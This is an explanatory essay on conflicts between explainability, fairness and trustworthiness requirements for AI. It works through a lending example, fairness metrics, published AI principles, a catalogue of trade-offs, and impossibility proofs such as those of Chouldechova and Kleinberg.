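# Conflicts among explainability, fairness and trustworthiness requirements for AI, and how a risk model can combine them

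## What explainability, fairness and trustworthiness mean

Governments, standards bodies and companies commonly require artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be explainable, fair and trustworthy, especially systems that help make decisions about people. Roughly, explainability concerns whether a person can understand how a system works or why it gave a particular output. Fairness concerns how its decisions affect different people and groups, and trustworthiness covers whatever makes a system deserve to be relied on. Most published principles include all three requirements, but sometimes a system cannot fully meet them all. How often that happens depends partly on how the terms are defined, because each has several meanings. For example, two people who disagree about whether fairness reduces accuracy may have different kinds of fairness in mind.

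Lending is a convenient example. A bank has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and of whether they repaid. A training procedure uses these records to produce a model, which gives each new applicant a score that estimates their chance of defaulting (failing to repay). The bank refuses everyone whose score is above a cut-off. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) use a similar example in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* and point out that it leaves out a lot. A real lender could, for instance, offer a longer loan at a lower interest rate instead of simply approving or refusing the application.

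### Explainability

Explainability is how well a given person can understand a system's workings or a particular output. The bank can pursue it in two ways.

A bank can use an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly. The usual example in lending is a scorecard. Suppose the bank gives three points for a missed payment in the past year and two points for debts above half of income, and refuses anyone with four points or more. An applicant with both problems has five points. She can redo the sum by hand and see that without the missed payment she would have had two points and received the loan. Mitchell and colleagues note that such simple models also help people catch nonsensical results. However, a model that is open to inspection can still be hard to understand. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*,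 warn that even decision trees and linear regressions often need further work before their intended users can follow them. Most applicants presumably could not follow a scorecard with two hundred lines.

The alternative is to keep an opaque model, such as a neural network with its many layers of intermediate calculations, and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Some of these methods list the most influential inputs. LIME, a widely used one, makes small changes to one applicant's data, records how the model's score changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have altered the decision, for example that the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant's debts had been 2,000 euros lower. LIME and counterfactual explanations are both local, meaning that they explain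 a single case. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all cases, and Kowald and colleagues note that it tends to take more computing.

Post-hoc explanations may not match what the model actually did, a problem that a scorecard does not have. How closely they match is called fidelity, or "faithfulness" in much of the technical literature. Kowald and colleagues report that methods that rank inputs can go wrong when the inputs are noisy or correlated. If people in certain postcodes also tend to have short employment histories, an explanation may attribute a refusal to employment history when the model relied mostly on postcode. The applicant might then stay in her job for another two years, apply again and be refused again. A common test of fidelity is to alter the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the score changes as it should. Asking applicants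 whether they find the explanation convincing does not test fidelity, because a convincing explanation can still be wrong about the model.

Whether an explanation is good also depends on who it is for. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) recommends fitting descriptions of a system to the reader's role, knowledge and skill. It is part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. A developer mainly wants to find faults. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a model treats the name Jamila as a warning sign because the training records happen to contain several defaulters with that name. A long technical list of influential inputs would expose this quickly. An auditor needs to see patterns across thousands of decisions, such as whether postcode is acting as a proxy for race, which no explanation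 of a single case can reveal.

A rejected applicant has little use for either, even if the explanation is technically excellent. She may want to know which factors weighed most in her case, or what she could change to get a different result. The encyclopedia leaves open whether fairness entitles her to one of these or both. It also cites the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who grounds a right to explanation in "informed self-advocacy". On this view, people need to know how decisions will be made so that they can plan, and how a past decision was reached so that they can correct mistakes.

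### Fairness

Much of the research on fairness in AI uses group fairness criteria, which require some statistic of a system's decisions to be equal across groups of people. One small table is enough to define the main ones. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, invent a lender with 100 applicants, 60 in an "orange" group and 40 in a "blue" group, and suppose that everyone's true behaviour is known. Their numbers, rearranged so that a refusal counts as the flag, look like this:

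| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, bank grants loan (correct) | 28 | 8 |
| Would repay, bank refuses (wrong) | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, bank refuses (correct) | 12 | 16 |
| Would default, bank grants loan (wrong) | 8 | 4 |
| Base rate: share of applicants who would default | 20 of 60 (33%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Share of applicants refused | 24 of 60 (40%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
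| False positive rate: share of repayers refused | 12 of 40 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| False discovery rate: share of refusals that are wrong | 12 of 24 (50%) | 12 of 28 (43%) |

Equal selection rates, also known as demographic or statistical parity, would require the bank to refuse the same share of each group. It refuses 40% of orange applicants and 70% of blue applicants, so it fails. This criterion doesn't depend on who would repay. As Garg and colleagues point out, even a perfect model would fail it, because the model would refuse exactly the people who would default, and they make up a third of one group and half of the other.

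There are still reasons to want equal selection rates. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the records may be misleading. Records that cover only loans from formal banks will understate how reliably some immigrant communities repay, because those communities have often borrowed informally. Someone might also accept the records as accurate but see the difference between the groups as the product of injustice.

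Equal false positive rates would require that applicants who would repay have the same chance of being wrongly refused, whichever group they belong to. In the table that chance is 30% for orange applicants and 60% for blue ones. Mitchell and colleagues associate this criterion with the viewpoint of the people the model assesses. A creditworthy blue applicant can complain that creditworthy orange applicants are refused half as often. A stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires the bank to lend to the same share of applicants who would default in each group. The bank lends to 40% of orange defaulters and 20% of blue ones, so it fails this requirement too.

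Equal false discovery rates, often called predictive parity, require that the share of refused applicants who would have repaid be the same in each group. This criterion is closer to the bank's viewpoint, because at the moment of decision the bank knows an applicant's score but not whether the applicant will repay. Half of the refusals in the orange group are mistaken, compared with 43% in the blue group. The same decisions therefore give orange applicants grounds for complaint under this criterion and blue applicants grounds under two others. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model provably cannot, in general, satisfy all of these criteria at once.

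The same metric name can mean different things in different sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people flagged, which is the false discovery rate. Garg and colleagues count repayment as the "positive" outcome, so a person who would have repaid but was refused a loan is a false negative. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which outcome each one counts as positive and which people are in the denominator.

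In practice, no bank has this table, because banks never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. They can directly observe only the refusal rates. To estimate the false positive rate or the false discovery rate, they must make assumptions about the refused applicants or lend to some of them as an experiment.

Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment, regardless of group statistics. It can conflict with the group criteria, as the table's numbers show. Suppose the bank lowers the blue group's refusal rate to 40% by relaxing the cut-off for blue applicants. It then refuses 16 of them instead of 28, so twelve more people get loans. Any orange applicant with the same score as one of those twelve is still refused, and can reasonably ask why. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*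 (2019) describes a similar case in which an employer adjusts a hiring model that favoured men, and a rejected man points to women with very similar qualifications who got interviews. The paper questions whether the two kinds of fairness are as distinct as this dilemma suggests.

One difficulty is deciding what "similar" means. If a bank refuses a Black applicant and accepts a white applicant with a higher income, the difference in income may seem to justify the decisions. But some of the philosophers in the encyclopedia entry think that lower income is partly what being Black in an unequal society consists of. On that view, anyone who treats the applicants as dissimilar because of their incomes has already assumed the answer. Withholding race from the model does not solve the problem, because other inputs, such as the postcode, often act as proxies that carry much of the same information.

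### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a system deserve reliance. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, argue that writers on AI confuse the two too often. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation from a model, including the refusal of a good applicant, trusts it too much, while one who ignores a reliable model trusts it too little. The bank should want appropriate reliance, in which the officer follows the model when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. The officer's trust may also have little to do with the model, because people trust or distrust the company behind a system as well, as Duenser and Douglas stress.

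The distinction between trust and trustworthiness matters a great deal for explainability. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with AI ethics principles. Of these, 108 discussed trust in relation to transparency and explainability, and 20 in relation to fairness. Many of the papers assumed that explanations build trust, but the available evidence was mixed. More trust is an improvement only if the system merits it, because an explanation that makes people more willing to follow a bad model does harm.

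Trustworthiness is usually an umbrella term. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: explainability, fairness, reliable performance, safety, security, privacy, and accountability (which NIST pairs with transparency). Kowald and colleagues list six requirements, also including explainability and fairness. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024) reviewed 254 papers and found that authors often use "responsible", "ethical" and "trustworthy" AI interchangeably, with "human-centred" AI close in meaning. Definitions of all four terms included explainability, fairness, privacy, security and safety.

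Since fairness is part of trustworthiness, a conflict between the two would literally be a conflict between a part and the whole. People who report such conflicts generally mean that fairness clashes with another part of trustworthiness, most often accuracy, robustness, security or privacy. NIST's definitions of these terms, several of which come from international standards, are fairly easy to apply to lending.

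- Accuracy is the closeness of a system's results to the true values. The lender in the table decides correctly in 64 cases out of 100.
- Robustness is the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances, for example when a recession changes who can repay.
- Security is protection against unauthorised access and use, including attempts to corrupt the training records or to steal the model.
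- Privacy covers the norms and practices that safeguard people's autonomy, identity and dignity, and for a loan model it largely comes down to what outsiders can learn about the people in its data.

Safety, which NIST defines as not endangering life, health, property or the environment, matters more for cars and medical devices than for loans. Privacy also has a precise technical version, differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees that a model's behaviour barely depends on any one person's data. This protects against an attacker with access to the model, who could otherwise sometimes work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding a measured amount of random noise to the data, the training process or the outputs.

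The requirements grouped under trustworthiness are not sharply separated. Kowald and colleagues treat accuracy and robustness as a single requirement, then explain that the two usually trade off. A face detector tuned to one camera angle and one kind of lighting may be very accurate until either changes, while a less specialised detector does slightly worse everywhere but fails less often. Fairness also overlaps with other requirements. The encyclopedia entry discusses views on which an inaccurate or inscrutable decision is unfair in itself, even if every group fares equally badly. On such views, a loss of explainability can be a loss of fairness. It is therefore safer to argue about specific quantities, such as a false positive rate or the fidelity of an explanation, than about broad terms such as "fairness" or "trustworthiness".

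### Human-centred development and risk

Human-centred development means building a system around the needs and rights of the people who use it or are subject to it, and around their control over it. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, traces the idea to the personal computer boom of the 1980s, when non-experts began using machines built for experts and designers had to start from what those users could do. For AI, Xu asks developers to work with people as well as for them, to build systems that strengthen human abilities instead of replacing them, and to leave final authority with humans. At the bank, this could mean involving applicants in designing refusal letters and letting a loan officer overturn the model's decisions.

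This approach identifies whose interests count, but it is less helpful when the people the system affects have different interests. A rejected applicant may want a detailed account of which past borrowers she resembled, while those borrowers may want their records to stay private. Orange and blue applicants would each prefer a different fairness criterion.

Risk offers a way to compare such claims. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and lists individuals, groups, organisations, society and the environment among those that may be harmed. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems, defines it in almost the same way, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). In the invented lender's table, the probability that a creditworthy applicant is wrongly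 refused is 0.3 for the orange group and 0.6 for the blue group. Estimating severity requires other information. Mitchell and colleagues note that being denied an education loan probably affects a person's life differently from being denied a loan of similar size for a holiday home, although the usual accuracy statistics count the two errors as equal.

A risk model is a procedure that restates each requirement as possible harms and weighs them by likelihood, severity and who bears them. It can also set minimum requirements that a design must meet before anyone considers trade-offs. For example, a bank might decide that every refused applicant must get a reason that accurately reflects how the model works, and compare only the designs that do this.

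### Four kinds of conflict

People who say that two requirements conflict can mean quite different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

Two requirements conflict logically when, given certain facts, meeting one makes it impossible to meet the other. Perfect accuracy and equal selection rates conflict whenever base rates differ, as the arithmetic in the lender's table shows. A logical conflict can be proved, so no better algorithm will remove it, but it can disappear if the facts change or if someone drops or loosens a requirement.

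A technical conflict occurs in particular models, methods or datasets. Kowald and colleagues report that models open to inspection often predict less accurately than complex ones, and NIST notes that privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. Such claims rest on experiments and hold for the cases tested. A bank might find that its scorecard predicts defaults as well as its neural network does, or that privacy techniques reduce accuracy less once it has more records.

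Psychological conflicts arise from how people react. For example, if a bank adds explanations to help its loan officers catch mistakes, the officers may become more willing to accept whatever the model recommends. Duenser and Douglas warn that explanations meant to foster trust could nudge users towards a preferred belief. Researchers have to watch people make decisions with and without the explanations, and count how often they follow good and bad advice, because the model's code would not reveal this effect. Training or a different screen design may change the result.

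Legal conflicts arise between rules with opposing requirements, and the evidence for them is in statutes and court decisions. Mitchell and colleagues note that the most profitable way to equalise selection rates generally uses group membership, both to estimate each applicant's chances and to set the cut-offs. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law in most contexts forbids using race or sex as a proxy for something like the likelihood of repayment. A bank could therefore know how to meet the fairness target but have no lawful way to do it. A legislature can remove that obstacle by amending the rule, and a bank in another country may not face it.

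## What published AI principles ask for and say about conflict

Three influential lists of AI principles appeared in 2019. In April, the European Commission published seven requirements in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group. In May, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries, most of them rich, published five principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In November, the Australian Government published eight in *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019). The lists compare as follows on three of the requirements that matter most here.

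| | EU guidelines | OECD principles | Australian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Explain systems and their decisions in a way that suits the person concerned | Where "feasible and useful", give plain information about the data, factors or logic behind an output | Give reasonable justifications for outcomes, including the key factors in a decision |
| Fairness | Avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to all and involve the people affected | Respect non-discrimination, equality, diversity, fairness and social justice | Avoid unfair discrimination against individuals, communities or groups; be inclusive and accessible |
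| Safety or robustness | Be secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan | Work appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions, without unreasonable risk | Work reliably for the intended purpose, with safety measures in proportion to the risk |

None of the three is legally binding. *Recital 27* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the expert group's requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". The OECD recommendation is a political commitment, which 47 jurisdictions had endorsed when the OECD published *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the 2024 revision. That revision was largely a response to generative AI. Among other changes, it asked for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and it clarified what information people should receive. Australia's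 list was voluntary from the start. In October 2025 the government published simpler guidance for industry, with six practices that build on the eight principles.

The fairness row would be of little help to the lender in the invented example. That lender refuses creditworthy blue applicants twice as often as creditworthy orange ones, while a larger share of its orange refusals are mistakes. All three lists include a principle against unfair bias or discrimination, but none of them specifies which of these two facts is unfair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise finds that no source in a group that includes the OECD principles chooses a fairness criterion. It traces the difficulty to Aristotle's rule that like cases deserve like treatment. The rule does not specify which cases count as alike, and neither does individual fairness.

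### Comparisons of many documents

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the contents of 84 documents on ethical principles for AI under eleven headings. Transparency, which they coded to include explainability, appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm, including through safety and security) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Trust appeared in only 28. No principle appeared in all 84. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) summarises a 2020 comparison of 36 prominent documents, which found 47 principles and grouped them into eight themes that also cover fairness, safety and explainability.

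These counts are fairly weak evidence of a growing consensus, though some writers have taken them as a sign of one. The United States and the United Kingdom issued more than a third of the documents that Jobin and colleagues found, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) add in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* that the overlap may be shallow, because the groups drafting principles had read similar papers and built on each other's work.

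The counts also group different demands together. The documents in the survey by Jobin and colleagues that wanted more disclosure differed on what to disclose, which could be source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or even investments in AI. A bank that publishes its model's source code and a bank that tells a rejected applicant why it refused her are both transparent in some sense, but only the second helps her. Some demands even contradict each other. The OECD's commentary on its own principle, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, states that transparency does not generally extend to source code, so it and a document that asks for source code would both count as supporting transparency, even though they conflict on what it requires.

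The meaning of fairness varies just as widely. Jobin and colleagues found that the term covered calls to remove bias from data, let people appeal, share the benefits of AI and protect workers from its effects on the labour market. Companies mentioned discrimination much less often than fairness or unwanted bias. National traditions may add further differences. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of Chinese and European principles, warns that people from different cultures can agree on a list of principles without understanding them in the same way.

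Published principles differ on whether increasing trust in AI should be a goal. Several documents, especially those from companies, include raising public trust as an aim. A smaller number contain the objection that more trust could mean less scrutiny of the companies that make AI. The distinction between trust and trustworthiness matters here too, because the word "trust" in a list of principles could refer to either.

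### Where the principles overlap

The right to challenge a decision shows how much the principles overlap. The OECD puts it under transparency, saying that people harmed by a system should get the information they need to contest its output. The Australian Government made contestability a separate principle and added that it works only if people have enough access to the information the algorithm used and the inferences it drew. The EU expert group put redress under accountability. Jobin and colleagues counted redress and the ability to challenge a decision as part of justice and fairness.

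In all these versions, explanation is partly a means to fairness. This matters for the bank because an explanation such as a general leaflet about how credit scoring works could nominally satisfy the transparency principle but still leave a rejected applicant unable to contest the decision.

Some principles are defined partly in terms of others. In the documents that Jobin and colleagues read, the harm that non-maleficence forbids is mainly discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily harm. A discriminatory loan model would therefore breach both fairness and non-maleficence, and a bank that counted breaches would count the same wrong twice. The OECD's accountability principle covers respect for all the other principles. The EU guidelines include accuracy in robustness, so any accuracy lost by using a simpler, more explainable model counts against robustness, whereas under the OECD's robustness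 principle systems need only "function appropriately".

### What the lists offer when principles conflict

The eight Australian principles include no instructions for handling conflicts between them. The closest provision is a sentence under human-centred values that permits interference with certain human rights where it is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate". This is a recognisable legal test for limits on rights, but the text doesn't extend it to other choices, such as between an accurate model and an explainable one.

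The OECD's Recommendation describes its principles as complementary and says they should be considered as a whole. The OECD commentary concedes that requiring explainability can reduce accuracy for some types of system, because developers may have to cut the number of variables to a set small enough for people to understand. It also mentions possible harm to privacy and security, and costs that fall hardest on small firms, but gives no procedure for resolving these conflicts. The Recommendation's wording arguably ranks fairness above explainability, because it calls for plain information about how a system reached an output only "where feasible and useful" and puts no such condition on fairness. A bank that struggled to meet both principles would therefore find it easier to drop the explanation.

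The EU expert group addressed conflict most fully. In its full guidelines, it accepts that the requirements can conflict and that some trade-offs are unavoidable, and it sets no fixed order of priority. It asks those responsible to identify the interests at stake, weigh the risks to ethical principles and fundamental rights, document the reasons for their choice and keep it under review. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form. (The European Commission's web summary of the seven requirements omits all this.) The procedure doesn't determine the result, because two banks could both follow it carefully and still equalise different error rates.

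These differences support Jobin and colleagues' conclusion that, across the documents as a whole, it remained unclear which principles should take priority and how to resolve conflicts between them. As an example, they note that many documents recommend larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, while many also recommend giving individuals more control over their data. If people in a small minority use that control to withhold their records, the bank will have less data about the group whose treatment it is trying to improve.

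### The argument for studying tensions

Whittlestone and colleagues argue that principles like these are too general to guide action, and that researchers should study the tensions between them instead. In their view, the more widely a principle is accepted, the less useful it tends to be in practice. Almost anyone can endorse AI for "the benefit of humanity", because the phrase commits them to very little. A promise not to develop autonomous weapons does guide action, and a company that breaks it can be held to account, but it covers only one sector and many people reject it.

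Other principles are specific but ignore conflict. A committee of the UK House of Lords stated that no AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should go into use unless it can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues reply that some algorithms diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but might not be able to meet this standard. Patients might reasonably prefer the better diagnosis. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a blog post on the OECD's AI site, suggests instead that in high-stakes uses a slight loss of accuracy may be acceptable if decisions become much easier to understand. Both positions seem defensible, and which is right in a given case depends on how much accuracy is lost, which no list of principles specifies.

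Whittlestone and colleagues use "tension" broadly, for any conflict in which it appears necessary to give up one value to realise another. Some tensions are strict, like a logical conflict. Many are contingent on current technology or institutions, and research might dissolve them. The four they consider most important are:

- using data to improve services, against privacy and autonomy
- more accurate predictions, against fair and equal treatment
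- personalised services, against solidarity and citizenship
- convenient automation, against self-actualisation and dignity.

The recommended response depends on the type of tension. A strict trade-off requires a choice, and they want the public involved in making it because a cost-benefit calculation can hide value judgements in its numbers. When a tension is contingent, another option is to wait and fund research, though they recognise that people go without the benefits in the meantime.

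The paper makes a conceptual argument with examples. The examples show that conflicts between principles are common enough to need a method, but they can't establish its claim that principles "inevitably" conflict. The paper leaves open whether each of the four tensions is strict or contingent.

### A catalogue of ten interactions

Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) list tensions at a more technical level in *Implementing Responsible AI*. They searched the literature for interactions between six properties: accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. Transparency here means disclosing details about a system, or telling people that they are dealing with one. They describe ten "tensions, trade-offs and other interactions", some of which are not conflicts. The right-hand column below classifies the support they cite.

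| Properties | Reported interaction | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Training a model to resist attacks can raise accuracy when data are few and tends to lower it when data are plentiful | Experiments |
| Accuracy and fairness | Fairness measures typically lower overall accuracy | Experiments |
| Accuracy and privacy | Differential privacy usually lowers accuracy slightly, and more for under-represented groups | Experiments |
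| Accuracy and explainability | Developers may choose a simpler model that is less accurate | Argument and interviews |
| Fairness and robustness | Resistance to attacks can widen gaps in accuracy; in text classification, robustness can improve fairness | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Fairness and privacy | Differential privacy tends to reduce fairness, though special model designs can soften the effect | Experiments and theory |
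| Fairness and transparency | Disclosure exposes unfairness but may help people exploit the system | Mostly argument |
| Privacy and robustness | The same method can serve both | Working methods; mutual support |
| Transparency and explainability | Understanding a system makes it easier to disclose how it works | Argument; mutual support |
| Transparency against privacy and robustness | Published details can help attackers and people trying to identify individuals in the data | Research on attacks; the size of the effect is disputed |

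Five of the ten rest largely on experiments, but even for these the summary is sometimes stronger than the evidence. Sanderson and colleagues write that fairness provisions never improve accuracy under any definition of fairness, citing four studies, which is little evidence for "never". The claim also seems inconsistent with their own definitions, since one of the two kinds of fairness they describe aims to maximise overall accuracy and could hardly reduce it. The entry makes more sense as a claim about group fairness.

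The entry on fairness and robustness also needs careful reading. A main study behind it measured gaps in accuracy between classes, the categories into which a model sorts its inputs, and these need not be groups of people. A model that becomes worse at recognising one type of object than another has a problem, but it is hard to call that unfairness.

Accuracy against explainability is probably the best-known conflict in the catalogue, but it has the weakest cited support. The catalogue cites published arguments and interviews with Australian developers, and notes that the two properties are not mutually exclusive, since a developer can adjust a model's complexity. A developer who reports giving up accuracy for a simpler model has described a real decision, but nobody knows how much accuracy was at stake unless both models were measured on the same data.

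The remaining two conflicts are plausible but depend on who receives the information. If the bank published its scorecard, an applicant could move a debt into a relative's name a week before applying and look safer than an equally indebted applicant who had not read it. Published details could similarly help attackers, though critics in computer security have long dismissed protection that relies on secrecy as "security through obscurity". Sanderson and colleagues suggest, as a compromise in both cases, giving the details to a trusted auditor and withholding them from the public. That helps with accountability but still leaves a rejected applicant without an explanation she can use.

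The catalogue has no entry for conflict between explainability and fairness. Its topics reflect what the literature covered, so the gap could mean that researchers had found little conflict there or that few had looked. For the same reason, the number of entries does not show how often conflicts occur in practice, and the catalogue gives no figures for their size.

### The case for broad principles

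People who favour broad principles can accept nearly all of this criticism, and in medicine they largely have. Medical ethics has long worked with four principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Whittlestone and colleagues report that even the strongest advocates of these principles regard them as guidelines. People still have to make them specific to a particular policy or clinical decision, and explain how to balance them when they conflict. On this view, a principle of fairness is meant to ensure that someone at the bank raises the question of how to choose between two error rates, but it should not be expected to settle that question.

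General principles also leave room for legitimate disagreement. Whittlestone and colleagues suggest that more individualist cultures may give privacy more weight than collectivist ones, and Jobin and colleagues caution that harmonising principles across countries should not eliminate moral pluralism. A list that specified how much privacy to trade for accuracy would probably attract far fewer signatures. The OECD's repeated phrase "appropriate to the context" seems deliberately general.

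The two camps disagree less than they first appear to, because both want someone to work out what the principles require in particular cases. The reply is convincing where an institution exists to do that work. Australian governments have tried to supply one for their own use of AI through the *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government*, which connects the eight principles to governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, technical standards and procurement. The reply is much less convincing where the organisation bound by a principle is also its only interpreter. A bank that decides for itself what fairness means has an obvious reason to prefer equal false discovery rates, which it can describe in terms of its own lending decisions, over equal false positive rates, which might oblige it to change its cut-offs for half its customers. Jobin and colleagues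 make the general point that the result of weighing risks against benefits depends on whose well-being counts and who does the weighing.

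## What can be proved about the conflicts

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally can't meet all the fairness criteria, so the bank has to choose between them. Researchers proved this in 2016 and 2017, and others have since looked for similar limits on fairness checklists, simple models and explanations. A proof covers only the systems that fit its assumptions, so its importance depends on how often those assumptions hold. Some of the newer results cover less than their titles suggest.

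### Fairness against fairness

The proofs came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates and reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool's precision was about equal for both groups. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome, which is one minus the false discovery rate.

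Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and connected. In her data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. When base rates differ like this, a tool with equal precision for both groups must have unequal error rates of some kind. The imbalance remained at the higher cut-off for "high risk" that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

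Her argument uses an identity that links precision, the base rate, the false positive rate and the false negative rate (among people who have the outcome, the share the model misses). For a group of N people with base rate p, it takes three steps:

1. In the group, pN people have the outcome. The model correctly flags all of them except the ones it misses, which makes pN × (1 − false negative rate) correct flags.
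2. Precision fixes how many wrong flags come with the correct ones. At a precision of 80%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. In general, the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags × (1 − precision) / precision.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome.

Putting these together, N cancels out:

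false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so its false positive rate has to be higher too. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of two groups, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and that its model has a precision of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both:

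| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters the bank refuses | 40 | 16 |
| All refusals | 50 | 20 |
| Repayers the bank refuses | 10 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A creditworthy applicant in the first group is four times as likely to be refused as one in the second. The bank can remove this inequality only by creating another one. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 5% at the same precision, it would have to catch 10 of that group's 50 defaulters instead of 40. It could also raise the second group's rate to 20% by refusing 12 more people who would have repaid, but then half of its refusals in that group would be mistakes.

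The identity allows one exception, a model that never flags anyone wrongly. Its false positive rate is zero in every group, and its false negative rates can also be equal. A bank could get close to this by refusing only applicants almost certain to default, but it would then have many more defaults.

Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates would affect sentences. Suppose a judge gives every high-risk defendant the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the two penalties. If the false positive rates are 20% and 5% and the penalties are twelve months apart, defendants in the first group who would not reoffend would serve 1.8 months longer on average than those in the second. She points out that some risk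 tools are meant to direct support to people instead of punishing them, and that being wrongly flagged as high-risk by such a tool may benefit a person.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone picks a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30%, for example, 30% really have the outcome.
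- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The bank's numbers can be used to illustrate the proof. Calibration implies that the scores in each group add up to the number of people in it who would default. Let x be the average score of repayers and y the average score of defaulters. The balance conditions require each average to be the same in both groups. The first group has 50 repayers and 50 defaulters, so 50x + 50y = 50, or x + y = 1. The second has 80 and 20, so 80x + 20y = 20, or 4x + y = 1. Both equations hold only when x = 0 and y = 1, so every repayer has a score of 0% and every defaulter a score of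 100%, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that this argument applies to human judgement as much as to algorithms, so a bank can't avoid the conflict by going back to loan officers. The argument also assumes the recorded outcomes are accurate. For COMPAS the usual record is a new arrest, and if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing. Better records might then reduce the conflict, though they could also increase it.

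Equal selection rates have a similar problem. A calibrated score averages out to the base rate in each group, so groups with different base rates can't have the same average score. Equal selection rates also limit accuracy. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites a proof by Zhao and Gordon that if a model selects both groups at the same rate, their error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. Suppose the groups' default rates are 50% and 20%, and the bank refuses 35 of every 100 applicants in each. In the first group, at least 15 defaulters get loans, and in the second, the bank refuses at least 15 people who would have repaid. The two error rates add up to 30 percentage points even if the bank knows exactly who will default.

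### No finite checklist is enough

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that meeting every item on a list of mutually compatible fairness criteria never guarantees that the two groups are alike in all respects, however long the list is. This holds even when the groups have equal base rates. A regulator therefore could not guarantee that the groups are alike by requiring banks to meet such a list.

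Each criterion on the list compares an average between the groups, such as the average score or the share of people refused. Suppose every orange applicant has a default score of 30%, while half of the blue applicants have 10% and the other half 50%. The averages are equal, so the bank passes a checklist that requires only equal average scores. But with a cut-off of 40%, the bank refuses half of the blue applicants and none of the orange ones. Even if the regulator adds equal refusal rates at 40% to the list, the groups can still differ at another cut-off.

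The general proof constructs a second group by dividing the first group's data into slices and changing their relative sizes. Each criterion on the list adds one equation that the changes must satisfy, and the requirement that the slices still add up to 100% adds another. Ten criteria therefore give eleven equations. With twelve slices there are twelve unknowns, one more than the number of equations, so some change in the sizes always satisfies them all. The resulting group differs from the first but meets every criterion. If the data can take infinitely many values, they can always be divided into enough slices.

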